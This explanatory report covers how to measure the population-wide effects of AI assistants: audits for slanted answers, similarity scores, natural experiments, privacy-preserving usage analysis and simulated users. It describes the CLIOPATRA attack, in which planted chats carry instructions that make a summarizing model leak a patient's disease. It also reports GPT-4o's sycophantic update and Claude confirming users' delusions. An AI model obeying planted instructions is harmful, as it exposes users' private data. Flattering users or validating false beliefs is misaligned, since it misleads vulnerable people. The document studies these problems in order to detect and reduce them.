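Entropy measures how hard it is to predict the next answer. It is the sum of −p × ln p over all the shares p. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives another effective number, which is 2.4 for the first set of shares and 3.6 for the second. Rare answers affect this number more than they affect the one based on concentration. If the fourth answer disappeared and its users got the first one instead, the concentration-based number would fall from 2.04 to 1.99, and the entropy-based one from 2.43 to 2.31. Both falls are small, so an auditor who cares about rare answers should also list the ones that have vanished.

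Neither number depends on which answer is most common. If the model's most common answer changed from one supplier to another, thousands of orders might move, but the effective number would stay at 2.0. To detect this, the auditor would have to compare the suppliers' shares directly.

### Small slants need large samples

A thousand answers are plenty for this audit, because a gap of 24 points in the leading answer's share is about eleven times its standard error. Slants can be much smaller. Suppose that one version of an assistant recommends leaving a job in 10% of replies and the next version does so in 10.5%. If a billion people asked, the difference would affect five million of them. The number of answers needed from each version is

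n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 stands for the usual 5% significance level, at which one test in twenty gives a false alarm when there is no difference. The 0.84 stands for 80% power, which means that the test detects a real difference of this size four times out of five. With rates of 10% and 10.5%, n is about 58,000. Halving the difference would roughly quadruple that, to about 230,000. With only 1,000 answers from each version, the auditor could reliably detect nothing smaller than a rise from 10% to about 14%.

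Providers have plenty of answers. ChatGPT reportedly handled 18 billion messages a week in mid-2025, or about 58,000 every two seconds, though few of them would concern any one question.

The formula assumes that the answers are independent. Suppose the auditor sends each of 58 phrasings 1,000 times, and answers to the same phrasing have a correlation of 0.01. The 58,000 answers then give an estimate only about as precise as 5,300 independent answers would, although putting the same phrasings to both versions would recover some of the lost precision. An auditor who tests 100 questions at the 5% level should also expect about five false alarms if the model has no slant.

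### What similarity scores pick up

Essays don't fall into a fixed set of options, so researchers usually turn them into embeddings and average the similarity over all pairs. This average can depend more on the texts' length than on their content. Liu and Shu (2026) report this in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, which rechecks an earlier study by Liu. The earlier study compared two political forums on Reddit and concluded that conservatives' comments shifted towards sameness after late 2022, while liberals' comments changed far less.

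Conservatives' comments shrank from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, and then stopped shrinking. Shorter comments look less alike with the embedding model Liu used, so similarity fell for three years and then levelled off, which looked like an effect of ChatGPT. To test whether comment length explained the result, Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, written by anyone in either forum at any time. The scrambled data still produced 81% of the difference between the two camps. When they compared only comments of similar length, the difference was no longer statistically significant with any of three embedding models.

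On two technical Stack Exchange sites, the error arose because answers got longer after ChatGPT's release. The answers appeared to become more alike, and the same swap fully reproduced this effect. The swap takes little computation because it reuses embeddings the researchers already have.

Similarity also rises when people talk about the same thing. In the Reddit forums, it jumped around the time of 30 major political events and returned to normal by the sixth week. Someone who saw only the jump could mistake a shared topic for a shared opinion.

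Correcting similarity scores can introduce new errors. Liu and Shu reanalysed the stories from Doshi and Hauser's experiment and found, as the original study had, that AI ideas made the stories more alike. But a common correction, which subtracts the average embedding and rescales what is left, reversed the result.

The answer also depends on which feature the researcher compares. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) studied programs submitted to contests on Kaggle, a data-science site, between 2019 and 2026. The wording of the code became more similar, but Burtch found no evidence that contestants' approaches to the problems did.

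### Similar compared with what?

A similarity score or an effective number is hard to interpret without a baseline. Jiang and colleagues, for example, describe the scores of their unrelated answers as a guide to the scale, not as a matched baseline.

The right baseline depends on the question. Comparing a finished assistant with its base model shows the effect of post-training, while comparing people who use the assistant with people who do the same task alone shows the effect of the assistance. Neither comparison shows whether the population has become less varied over time. For example, if most people once took their advice from the same magazine, and that advice had an effective number of 1.5, an assistant whose advice had an effective number of 2.0 would have added variety.

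*Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) criticizes an earlier design for measuring agreement among models on one scale and agreement among people on another, so the two can't be compared to see who agrees more. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) reports that most of the studies it reviews compare text written entirely by AI with text written entirely by people, which leaves out people who write with AI's help.

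*Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) offers a measure that includes these writers and doesn't depend on the scale:

share of homogenization retained = (final texts − unassisted texts) / (AI drafts − unassisted texts)

Each term is an average similarity. Suppose unassisted texts score 0.50, the AI's first drafts score 0.70, and the texts people submit score 0.60. Half of the extra similarity then remained after people edited the drafts. A different embedding model might give 0.20, 0.40 and 0.30 for the same texts, but the fraction that remained would still be half.

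Showing harm requires measuring what happened to people, such as how many buyers lost their supplier at once or how many applicants no employer would interview. Statistics about outputs can't show harm, even with a good baseline. For example, a thousand identical warnings about mixing bleach and ammonia have an effective number of 1, but in this case uniformity is ideal.

### Choices that coincide

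Simultaneous action shows up in totals. Suppose 10,000 investors each have a 1% chance of selling in any given hour. If they decide independently, about 100 of them sell each hour, and that total typically varies by about 10. As with the bank's house valuations, a correlation of only about 0.01 between any two investors is enough to raise the typical variation to about 100, which is obvious in the hourly totals.

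The totals don't show why people acted together, because bad news also makes many people sell. Comparing their choices with what an AI would have advised can help narrow down the cause. In the research Koziatek describes, almost as soon as ChatGPT came out, retail trades began to follow the sentiment that AI found in company information, and they stopped following it during outages. Short sellers, who bet on falling prices, had followed it before ChatGPT existed, presumably using their own machine learning.

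Feedback is harder to detect. Comparing behaviour before and after adoption, as Sourati and colleagues did for writing, also captures the effects of everything else that changed in the meantime. Checking forecasts against outcomes can miss feedback entirely, because a forecast that makes itself true looks accurate. The bank whose high interest rates cause some of the defaults it predicts would pass this check every year. It would have to offer a different rate to some randomly chosen applicants to find out how its rates affect defaults.

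### Randomized access

In the clearest design, researchers decide at random who may use AI. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) randomly assigned students to study a topic with or without access to AI. About a week later, all of them wrote an essay without it. Comparing the two groups' essays can show whether AI has an effect that outlasts its use. An earlier experiment, *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024), randomly assigned 61 students to do creative tasks with or without ChatGPT, and found that the ChatGPT group's ideas remained more alike after it was taken away. With so few students, the result needs repeating.

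Companies can randomize access to an AI tool within a working service, as Alibaba did when it gave some of its customer service agents an AI assistant. The agents could ignore its suggestions, so *Generative AI in Action* (2026) separates the effect of access from the effect of use. If, for example, access raised the similarity of replies by 0.02 and 40% of agents used the assistant, the effect on those who used it would be 0.02 / 0.40 = 0.05, assuming that access had no effect on agents who didn't use it.

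Experiments that randomly give some individuals access to an assistant can miss population-scale harms, because these harms often also affect people without access. If an assistant's advice makes a share price collapse, investors without access see the same price as everyone else, so comparing the two groups would suggest that the assistant had no effect on it. Researchers can reduce this problem by randomizing whole towns, schools or markets instead of individuals.

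### Staggered launches

A company that launches a product in some countries before others makes a similar comparison possible, although the countries aren't chosen at random. On the petition site Change.org, users in the United States, Britain and Canada got full access to an AI writing tool eleven weeks before users in Australia did. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) compared how petitions changed in the first three countries with how they changed in Australia over the same period. Subtracting Australia's change from the change in the other three removes the effect of anything that affected all four countries equally.

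By this estimate, the tool raised the average similarity between petitions by 0.056, or 23%. It also made the median petition 49% longer, so Liu and Shu list the study among those whose similarity scores may partly reflect length. They don't show that length affected the scores, but swapping petitions for others of the same length could show whether it did.

The study also shows that changes in the text may be a poor guide to their consequences. Independent raters found the petitions written with access to the tool better written and more persuasive, but the share that received a comment within 30 days fell by an estimated 2.5 percentage points, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Corpus and colleagues suggest that the petitions may have lacked substance, that readers may have suspected AI, or that people may have done less to promote petitions they hadn't really written.

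### Outages and bans

Outages cut off all of an assistant's users at once and without warning, so they are suited to studying effects that appear within minutes. In a study that used outages to examine herding, He notes that the estimates are too low if investors switched to other chatbots. An earlier study by Cheng and colleagues covered eight outages in 2023. Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market* reports that trading volume fell by roughly 10%, and by more among institutional investors than retail investors. This strengthens the suspicion that professionals who also lost access helped calm the market in He's study.

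Outages at stockbrokers make it clearer which investors have stopped trading. Eaton, Green and colleagues (2022) found in *Retail Trader Sophistication and Stock Market Quality* that prices of stocks popular with retail investors became less volatile when the trading app Robinhood had outages, but more volatile when traditional retail brokers did. The effect of losing retail investors therefore depends on which ones drop out, and a ChatGPT outage doesn't show which ones did.

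National bans last longer. Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT on 31 March 2023, and the service returned on 28 April. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues explain in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (2023) that the ban makes a good natural experiment because the regulator acted on privacy grounds and without warning, when many Italians already used ChatGPT. In the published version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025), they compare financial analysts in Italy with foreign analysts who covered the same companies. The analysts in Italy issued fewer forecasts during the ban, and the ban also made forecasts less accurate. This is evidence that ChatGPT had been useful to them, but it doesn't show whether ChatGPT had made their forecasts more alike.

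Bans also don't stop all AI use. Bertomeu and colleagues cite a study in which programmers' output recovered after a few days, while searches for ways around the block increased. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) and Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) both used the ban to study programmers on GitHub, but other AI tools were still available, so these studies compare more AI use with less, rather than with none. A four-week ban is also too short to undo habits of writing or thought that took years to form.

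### When approval pointed the wrong way

Providers routinely run randomized experiments called A/B tests, in which they give some users a new version of a product and compare them with users of the old one. But even a perfectly randomized test is misleading if it measures the wrong outcome.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened with an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, or overly agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

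Before the launch, most of OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said that it felt slightly off. None of the required tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI decided to trust the positive results. It finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April 2025. By Sunday it had noticed a problem and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

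A larger A/B test would not have helped, because it would only have measured more precisely how much people liked the answers, and people liked answers that were bad for them. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Asking the same users a month later whether they regretted a decision might have given a different result from their same-day ratings.

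Some of the flattery was obvious in single conversations, and a grader looking for it could have found it, so the episode is not a pure case of population-scale harm. A much weaker tendency to flatter could pass every check of single conversations and still raise approval. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems, even when A/B tests look good.

### Who could do the measuring

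Providers know what people asked, what the model answered and which version of the model each person used. They could measure the slant and variety of real answers if they had a way to protect users' privacy while doing so. They usually don't know what people did next. Brokers, employers, election authorities and road agencies know more about that, but they don't know which people were following an assistant's answer.

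Outside auditors can run the 1,000-user audit on any public model, but their users are invented and have no saved memories or earlier conversations to influence the answers. The auditors also choose the questions, and may miss the ones on which real users get slanted answers.

Researchers can sometimes study cause and effect with little information from the company providing the AI. Corpus and colleagues couldn't reliably tell which petitions people had written with AI, but the petitions were public and Change.org's staff confirmed when the tool had launched in each country. The study of trading during outages used outage times from OpenAI's public status page. If providers published the date and country of every major launch, and staggered launches across countries, outsiders could run more such studies without seeing any conversations.

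## What can providers learn from usage without exposing users?

To find out whether thousands of people received the same advice, a provider has to examine what its assistant told them. Those conversations also contain diagnoses, company secrets and family quarrels, and there are far too many of them for employees to read. Usage analysis, which looks for overall patterns in large numbers of real AI conversations, therefore leaves most of the reading to AI. Researchers see only counts and short descriptions, but even these can identify someone.

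### How Clio works

The best-documented system for this is Anthropic's Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it turns a sample of conversations into a list of topics:

1. A model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what task the user wanted done. These answers are called facets. The model has instructions to leave out private details.
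2. Clio turns the answers into embeddings and groups similar ones together.
3. It drops any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A model reads a sample from each remaining group and writes a title and a summary, again with instructions to leave out private details.
5. A model checks the summaries, and Clio removes any group whose summary still contains private information.

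Suppose the only dentist in a village of 100 people asks for help with a letter telling patients that the practice is closing. The first step might summarize this as "write a letter about closing a business". If only three accounts had made such requests, the third step would remove the group. If enough accounts had made them, the dentist's request would appear only as part of a larger topic.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew, and it put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. In a check on 5,000 real conversations, they found no private information in the final output. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

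Anthropic has already used Clio to find a pattern that per-output review missed, in which many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of these conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts were a coordinated network producing spam, and Anthropic removed them. Here the users were causing the harm, but comparing conversations could also reveal repetition in Claude's answers.

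To act against such accounts, Anthropic has to know whose they are. When it uses Clio for safety work, it switches off the third and fifth steps, and a few authorized employees can trace results back to accounts. Users' privacy therefore depends on Anthropic's internal rules as well as on Clio's design.

### What the protections do not guarantee

Clio's protections work only if models follow instructions and large groups really contain many people. Tamkin and colleagues say formal guarantees are difficult to give for detailed written summaries, so they rely on several layers of protection and on tests.

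Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz showed in *CLIOPATRA* (2026) that an attacker can defeat all the layers at once. They ran their own copy of Clio on 1,000 public chats, to which they added invented patients. The attacker knew a patient's age, gender and one symptom, and wanted to learn the disease. The attacker could fill the patient's group with dozens of similar chats containing instructions that made the summary reveal the disease.

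When the copy of Clio ran on Claude models, the attacker named the right disease for 39% of patients. Some of this was guesswork, since an attacker who never saw Clio's output got 22% right. In another version, the attacker gave an answer only when a summary revealed one, which happened for 17% of patients with Claude models and 65% with Alibaba's Qwen models. Almost every answer was correct.

The attack worked less often on larger collections. With 100,000 chats and Claude models, it exposed only 2% of patients, even though the attacker now knew five symptoms. The model that runs Clio's final check flagged none of the 163 summaries that gave away a disease, and it gave more than half of them the top mark for privacy. Its explanations treated age, gender and a common illness as details that don't identify anyone, but in combination they sometimes do.

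Anthropic considers planted chats possible but impractical. In its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), it says that it reveals a study's collection period only afterwards, and that planted chats would have to survive random sampling. If a study samples one conversation in 1,000, an attacker would need to plant about 50,000 chats to get 50 into the sample, and the victim's own chat would still have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being included. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers now help to design these studies, so those researchers or people they know could learn the details in advance. That would help an attacker time the planted chats, but it would not put a particular victim's chat in the sample.

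Anthropic also gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from its published results. They identified nobody, but they linked one group to a popular open-source project. They worked from the finished results, so the exercise did not test planted chats.

Summaries that quote users can leak private information without any attack. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) planted fake email addresses, phone numbers and other traceable text in 3,000 artificial conversations, and had a program describe each group of conversations by quoting examples. The planted text appeared in the descriptions of 50 of the 52 groups that contained any. When Mehta published only groups of at least 25 conversations and blanked out anything that looked like a contact detail, nothing leaked. This was partly because the filter also had patterns for recognizing the planted text. Clio has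 its models paraphrase, so the experiment doesn't show how often Clio leaks.

The experiment shows that a minimum group size can remove many topics while losing few conversations. The number of published groups fell from 54 to 32, but the 22 missing groups had contained only about 7% of the planted text, and so probably about 7% of the conversations.

### Differential privacy

Exact counts can also reveal too much. Anthropic gives the example of a group of 100 conversations in which 70% of users showed low frustration and 29% medium. Even if the system hides the last category because it is too small, anyone can work out that one user was highly frustrated.

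Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that a published statistic barely depends on any one person's data. The usual method is to add random noise. Suppose a provider counts the conversations about bankruptcy in one town. The true count is 100 if Ann asked and 99 if she didn't. A neighbour who knew about the other 99 could learn from the exact count whether Ann had asked.

Now suppose the provider adds a random number to the count before publishing it. The number is 0 with probability 1/3, +1 or −1 with probability 1/6 each, +2 or −2 with probability 1/12 each, and so on, with the probability halving at each step.

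| Published count | Probability if Ann asked | Probability if Ann did not ask |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | 1/12 | 1/6 |
| 99 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| 100 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 101 | 1/6 | 1/12 |

Whether Ann asked changes the likelihood of any published count by at most a factor of two. If a neighbour thought there was a 10% chance that she had asked, seeing a count of 100 would raise it to 18%, the most any count could. The noise is typically about 2, which hardly matters for a count of 10,000 but makes a count of 3 almost useless.

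In the general definition, a method M is differentially private if, for any two collections of data x and x′ that differ by one record, and any set of results E,

P(M(x) is in E) ≤ e^ε × P(M(x′) is in E) + δ

In Ann's case e^ε is 2, so ε is about 0.69, and δ is 0. A smaller ε means more privacy and more noise. The number δ, which is usually tiny, allows for rare results that break the limit. If a provider publishes several statistics about the same people, the ε values add up, so the provider has to set a cap on the total, called a privacy budget.

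### Building the guarantee into the analysis

Google's Urania produces summaries like Clio's with this guarantee. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, explain that it adds noise at three points:

- Urania sorts conversations into groups around central points, which it calculates with noise.
- It adds noise to the size of each group and skips groups that then seem too small.
- For a sample of conversations in each remaining group, a model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. Urania counts the keywords and adds noise to the counts.

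Another model then writes a summary from the most common keywords, without access to any conversation. The total ε is the sum of the ε values for the three points.

Limiting each conversation to five keywords means it can change at most five keyword counts, so a moderate amount of noise can hide it. The limit also restricts attackers, since a planted chat that takes control of the model can only make it pick the wrong words from the list. The list has to be safe to use, so Urania builds it from public conversations or with differential privacy.

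This privacy protection removes detail. If the keyword list includes "university" and "career" but not "computer science", a summary could report that people ask what to study, but not that they all get the same answer. The noise Urania adds can also make an empty group seem large enough to summarize, and the group then gets random keywords and a summary of a topic that doesn't exist.

Annamalai and colleagues report that even with weak privacy settings, Urania does substantially worse than a system without its privacy guarantee on several measures, including how many topics it covers. But Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, cite tests in which evaluators preferred Urania's summaries to ones made without privacy protection. Both results can be true if Urania describes common topics well but leaves out rare ones.

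Urania also withstood the attack on medical chats better. With ε at 25, the attacker's answers were right only 15 to 51% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 100% against Clio. With ε at 50, they were right 58 to 100% of the time. These are very loose settings. With ε at 25, a result could in principle be 72 billion times as likely with a person's conversation as without it. The attacker did badly mainly because the noise sometimes put the wrong disease in the summary. (Kairouz, one of the researchers behind the attack, also helped to develop Urania.)

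Tucker-Ray and colleagues used much stricter privacy settings when they applied Urania to image requests. They studied 2.1 million conversations with Gemini from early 2026, sorted them into about 800 groups, and had a model answer 21 yes-or-no questions about each conversation, such as whether the user wanted a different background. The researchers did not look at any images or individual prompts, and they dropped groups of fewer than 50 conversations. The total ε was at most 0.04, so including any one conversation could make a result at most about 4% more likely.

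That guarantee applies to each conversation rather than each person. For someone with 100 conversations in the data, the limit on ε rises to 4, which allows a result to be about 55 times as likely with their data as without it. Because the questions were about what users requested, the study also can't show whether Gemini's images looked alike.

Differential privacy limits what the published results reveal, but on its own it doesn't stop a provider from reading the raw conversations. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin et al., 2025) describes Google's separate system for preventing this. A user's device encrypts the data before uploading it and attaches a list of the programs that may process it. Only those programs receive the decryption keys, and they run in a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a computer that even its operator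 can't look into. There, a language model sorts each upload into categories, and the system releases only counts with added noise.

The programs are open source and Google records them in a public log, so outsiders can check what happens to the data. Google already uses the system in its products. Users still have to trust the company that makes the chips, and someone might learn something about the data from side channels, such as how long a calculation takes or how large an encrypted file is. Here too, the guarantee applies to each upload separately rather than to everything a person uploads.

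### Findings that need many conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the best example of what usage analysis can find. The researchers used Clio to look for conversations that might give users false beliefs, make moral judgments for them, or take over their personal decisions. A small model screened 1.5 million Claude conversations from December 2025, and a stronger model rated the relevant ones on a four-level scale from none to severe.

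The most common severe problem was a risk of distorted beliefs, for example when Claude confirmed a user's delusion. It appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Someone who read 100 random conversations would have a 93% chance of seeing none. But Sharma and colleagues calculate that 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 such cases. Moderate or severe problems of any of the three kinds appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in less than 1% of those about software development.

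These rates are approximate. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a person's rating, but that measure counts a rating of "moderate" as agreeing with a rating of "severe".

A reviewer could recognize a severe case from a single conversation, but could not tell how common such cases were, whether they were increasing, or how users usually reacted. To study trends and reactions, Sharma and colleagues used a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The share with moderate or severe problems rose between late 2024 and late 2025, including within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects can't fully explain the trend. But the people who leave ratings may have changed. For example, as models make fewer obvious mistakes, fewer users will leave ratings to complain about them, and other conversations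 will make up more of the sample.

Users gave the worrying conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, except when they showed signs of having acted against their own values on Claude's advice, often with regret. Ratings were above average even when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, presumably because they didn't know it was false. A company that trained directly on these ratings could therefore make the problem worse, as OpenAI's use of ratings may have helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. However, Sharma and colleagues tested a model of the kind that scores answers during training, and it neither strongly favored nor strongly penalized such answers.

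In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at about that time, according to Sharma and colleagues, so this would be about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI also found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of weekly users.

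False alarms could account for much of such a small percentage. If the true figure were 0.05%, and a detector found all those users but also wrongly flagged 0.1% of everyone else, it would report 0.15%. OpenAI accepts some false alarms to miss fewer real cases, and warns that small differences in method can change the figures significantly. Some people in any large population are in crisis, so the figures aren't evidence that ChatGPT caused the distress, but they show how many vulnerable people a small flaw in its answers could reach.

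### From what people ask to what they are told

Most published usage figures describe what people ask. For example, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports that practical advice is now the largest category of ChatGPT requests, at 28.1%. Correlated advice could therefore affect many people, but the figure doesn't show whether any two of them were told the same thing.

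Sometimes there are too few relevant conversations to study the answers. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports, for example, that requests for voting recommendations make up only about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude. Its sample of 250,000 conversations therefore contained at most about 25 such requests, and a minimum group size of 50 would remove them all. To find the 58,000 answers needed to detect a half-point slant, Anthropic would have to search about 580 million conversations.

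Outside researchers have used Clio to study their own questions. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations. They wrote questions for Claude to answer about each conversation and saw only totals and summaries. The Stanford team found that over half the conversations involved tasks with serious consequences, and that people usually adapted what Claude produced instead of using it word for word. None of the teams studied whether different users received the same advice.

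A researcher could measure this with multiple-choice questions. To study advice about university courses, for example, a model could answer these for each conversation:

1. Does the user ask what subject to study?
2. Which subject did the user favour before the assistant gave any advice?
3. Which subject did the assistant recommend most strongly?
4. Which strengths and interests did the user mention?

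The last three would need fixed lists of answers, including "none" and "other". Anthropic warns that Claude will find an answer in every conversation if a question doesn't allow for there being none. Suppose the analysis finds 10,000 conversations with a clear answer to both the second and third questions:

| Subject | Favoured by the user | Recommended by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 3,000 | 6,000 |
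| Medicine | 2,500 | 2,000 |
| Law | 2,500 | 1,500 |
| Design | 2,000 | 500 |

The effective number of subjects falls from 3.9 to 2.4, so the assistant's advice is less varied than what the users had in mind. The fourth question helps to show whether there was a good reason for this. If the assistant recommends computer science both to people who love drawing and to people who love debating, it is probably giving too little weight to their differences. If nearly everyone who gets that advice is good at maths and enjoys programming, the agreement may be sensible.

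Protecting privacy would barely affect this study's results. The study counts each conversation once, under one of 16 combinations of favoured and recommended subject. If the provider added the same noise to each count as it did to the bankruptcy count, every total in the table would typically be off by only about 4.

Privacy protections remove more useful information when the harm depends on small groups or exact timing. A researcher who wanted separate hourly counts of advice to buy and advice to sell shares in each of 5,000 companies would need 240,000 counts a day, most of them close to zero. A few dozen orders might be enough to move the price of a rarely traded share, but if counts below 50 were withheld, the researcher would not see the advice behind those orders.

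Mislabelled conversations would probably be a bigger problem than noise in the study of university advice. If the model that reads the conversations tends to mistake a balanced answer for a recommendation of computer science, it will find agreement that isn't there. Anthropic reports that its pilot's results depended on how researchers worded their questions, and that mistakes were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations. Some questions that worked well in initial tests on WildChat, the public collection of ChatGPT conversations, gave misleading results on Claude's. Clio's published accuracy figures come from tests on topics, so they don't show how accurately it would judge Claude's behaviour. The researcher could test the questions on artificial conversations with known recommendations, and repeat the analysis using a different company's model to read the conversations.

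Clio's automatically generated groups would be a poor substitute for a fixed set of answers. According to Anthropic, two runs on the same data produce different groups, and differences in their size may be due to chance. Each study also uses a new random sample, so researchers can't follow the same users to see whether the AI's advice changed their minds.

The results would cover only one provider's users. If other providers asked the same questions with the same lists of answers, anyone could add up their published tables, although people who consulted several assistants would count more than once. The tables still wouldn't show what people went on to study. Researchers would need university admissions figures to see whether applications for computer science rose after assistants began recommending it more often.

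## Can simulated populations show the effects before release?

Usage analysis can find a harm only after people have started using a model. To look for one earlier, a developer could simulate a population of users with language models, give them all the assistant at once, and then tally their beliefs or choices. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists simulation as a possible evaluation method.

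### Building the population

Each simulated person is an agent, a language model given a description of someone to imitate. This description, or persona, may be a few demographic facts, survey answers or an interview transcript. The agent also has a memory of what it has read and said, and a list of contacts. *Generative Agents* (2023) made this design well known with Smallville, a simulated town of 25 inhabitants.

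The simulation also needs rules for which information each agent sees. *OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a social media simulator in which agents see popular posts from accounts they follow and posts matching their interests from accounts they don't. When the researchers removed this recommendation system, information spread much less.

To test an assistant, researchers simulate the same starting population with and without it, or with two versions of it. They compare results across the whole population, such as the average opinion, the spread of opinions or the share of agents who choose the most popular option. Runs with the same setup will differ by chance, so researchers need several runs of each version.

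### The same discussions with and without an assistant

*GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (Grisold and Schneider, 2026) is the closest thing to this experiment so far. Grisold and Schneider report simulating 50,000 group discussions of 50 controversial statements, such as that parents should have the right to genetically modify their unborn children. Over seven rounds, agents rated their agreement on a five-point scale, gave a reason, and heard a contact's rating and reason. They talked most often to contacts who resembled them and remembered their last four exchanges. In most versions of the simulation, they also consulted an assistant.

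In mixed groups, a neutral assistant with no information about its users changed the average final rating by 0.07 points. An assistant instructed to disagree changed it by 0.12 points, or by 0.21 if it was also given profile details such as the user's religion. Among like-minded agents, the neutral assistant's effect rose to 0.12, perhaps because it interrupted the way they reinforced one another.

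These figures ignore the direction of each change, so chance alone would make them greater than zero. They also describe average ratings, which don't measure lost variety. Grisold and Schneider repeated the simulation with three models simulating the people. The results were largely consistent across models on which kinds of assistant had the most influence (correlations of 0.65 to 0.96), but much less consistent on which statements were affected (0.30 to 0.38). A developer could learn that profiles probably make an argumentative assistant more influential, but not how that assistant would affect opinion on gene editing.

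### What a million agents add

OASIS can simulate up to a million agents, but a run of that size took 24 powerful graphics processors up to a week. The run simulated only three hours, in 60 three-minute steps. An ordinary agent had a 1% chance of being active in any step, so more than half of ordinary agents would never have done anything. A run this short can show how a rumour spreads in an afternoon, but not how years of using an assistant would affect people.

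Yang and colleagues compared smaller simulations with 198 real cases of posts spreading on Twitter. The error was about 30%, and the simulated chains of reposts were shorter than the real ones. The agents also copied one another more than people do. When a Reddit comment started with one dislike, agents tended to go along with it, while real users tended to correct it.

*AgentSociety* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation of more than 10,000 agents with homes, jobs, needs and friends. The five million interactions it reports are only about one day's worth for 10,000 agents. Each agent had roughly 490 interactions a day. About nine were messages to other agents, and most of the rest were requests for information about its surroundings.

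In one experiment, Piao and colleagues simulated an economy with and without a basic income of $1,000 a month. The payments raised spending and reduced depression, as in a real trial in Texas. This confirms the direction of the effects but not their size, and the model's training data may have included reports of basic income trials.

Newer projects have far more personas. *S²-MAS* (2026) has 500 million and *MatrAIx* (2026) has 8.3 billion, about one for every person alive. More agents reduce random error, but not an error that all the agents share, like the one in the bank's house valuations.

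Companies have begun to test assistants on simulated users. *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (Zhu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve studies with industry partners, including tests of a home assistant and a car assistant. One study simulated 50 drivers in two otherwise identical versions, one that volunteered its preferences and one that waited for the car assistant to ask. When the task was to cancel a stop, the assistant satisfied drivers' preferences 18 to 44 percentage points more often if they volunteered them, depending on which model played the drivers. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) used digital copies of shoppers to evaluate Amazon's assistant Rufus.

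These tests measure how well the assistant serves each user, so on their own they would not show that it sends every driver to the same café.

### How closely agents match people

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to copy real individuals. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. Participants also answered surveys, and again two weeks later. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 answers questions in the role of each participant. The questions come from the General Social Survey, a widely used survey of American attitudes.

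| Source of the answer | Agreement with the participant |
|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Agent with demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Agent with the interview | 69.4% |
| Agent with the interview and surveys | 72.8% |
| The participant, two weeks later | 79.5% |

Agents built from demographic facts predicted participants' answers hardly better than assuming that everyone gives the most common answer. They also exaggerated the link between attitudes and political ideology, with an average correlation of 0.57, compared with 0.26 among the participants. Their answers varied less too, with a standard deviation only 70% as large as the participants'. For agents built with interviews and surveys, it was 87% as large.

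Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) found larger problems in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built digital twins, agents that each imitate one real person, from people's answers to more than 500 questions. They then ran 19 new studies, covering 164 outcomes, on both the people and their twins. The average correlation between a person's answers and their twin's was only 0.20, and the twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the outcomes. The twins' average answer was typically off by about a third of a standard deviation, making it about as precise as the average answer from ten people.

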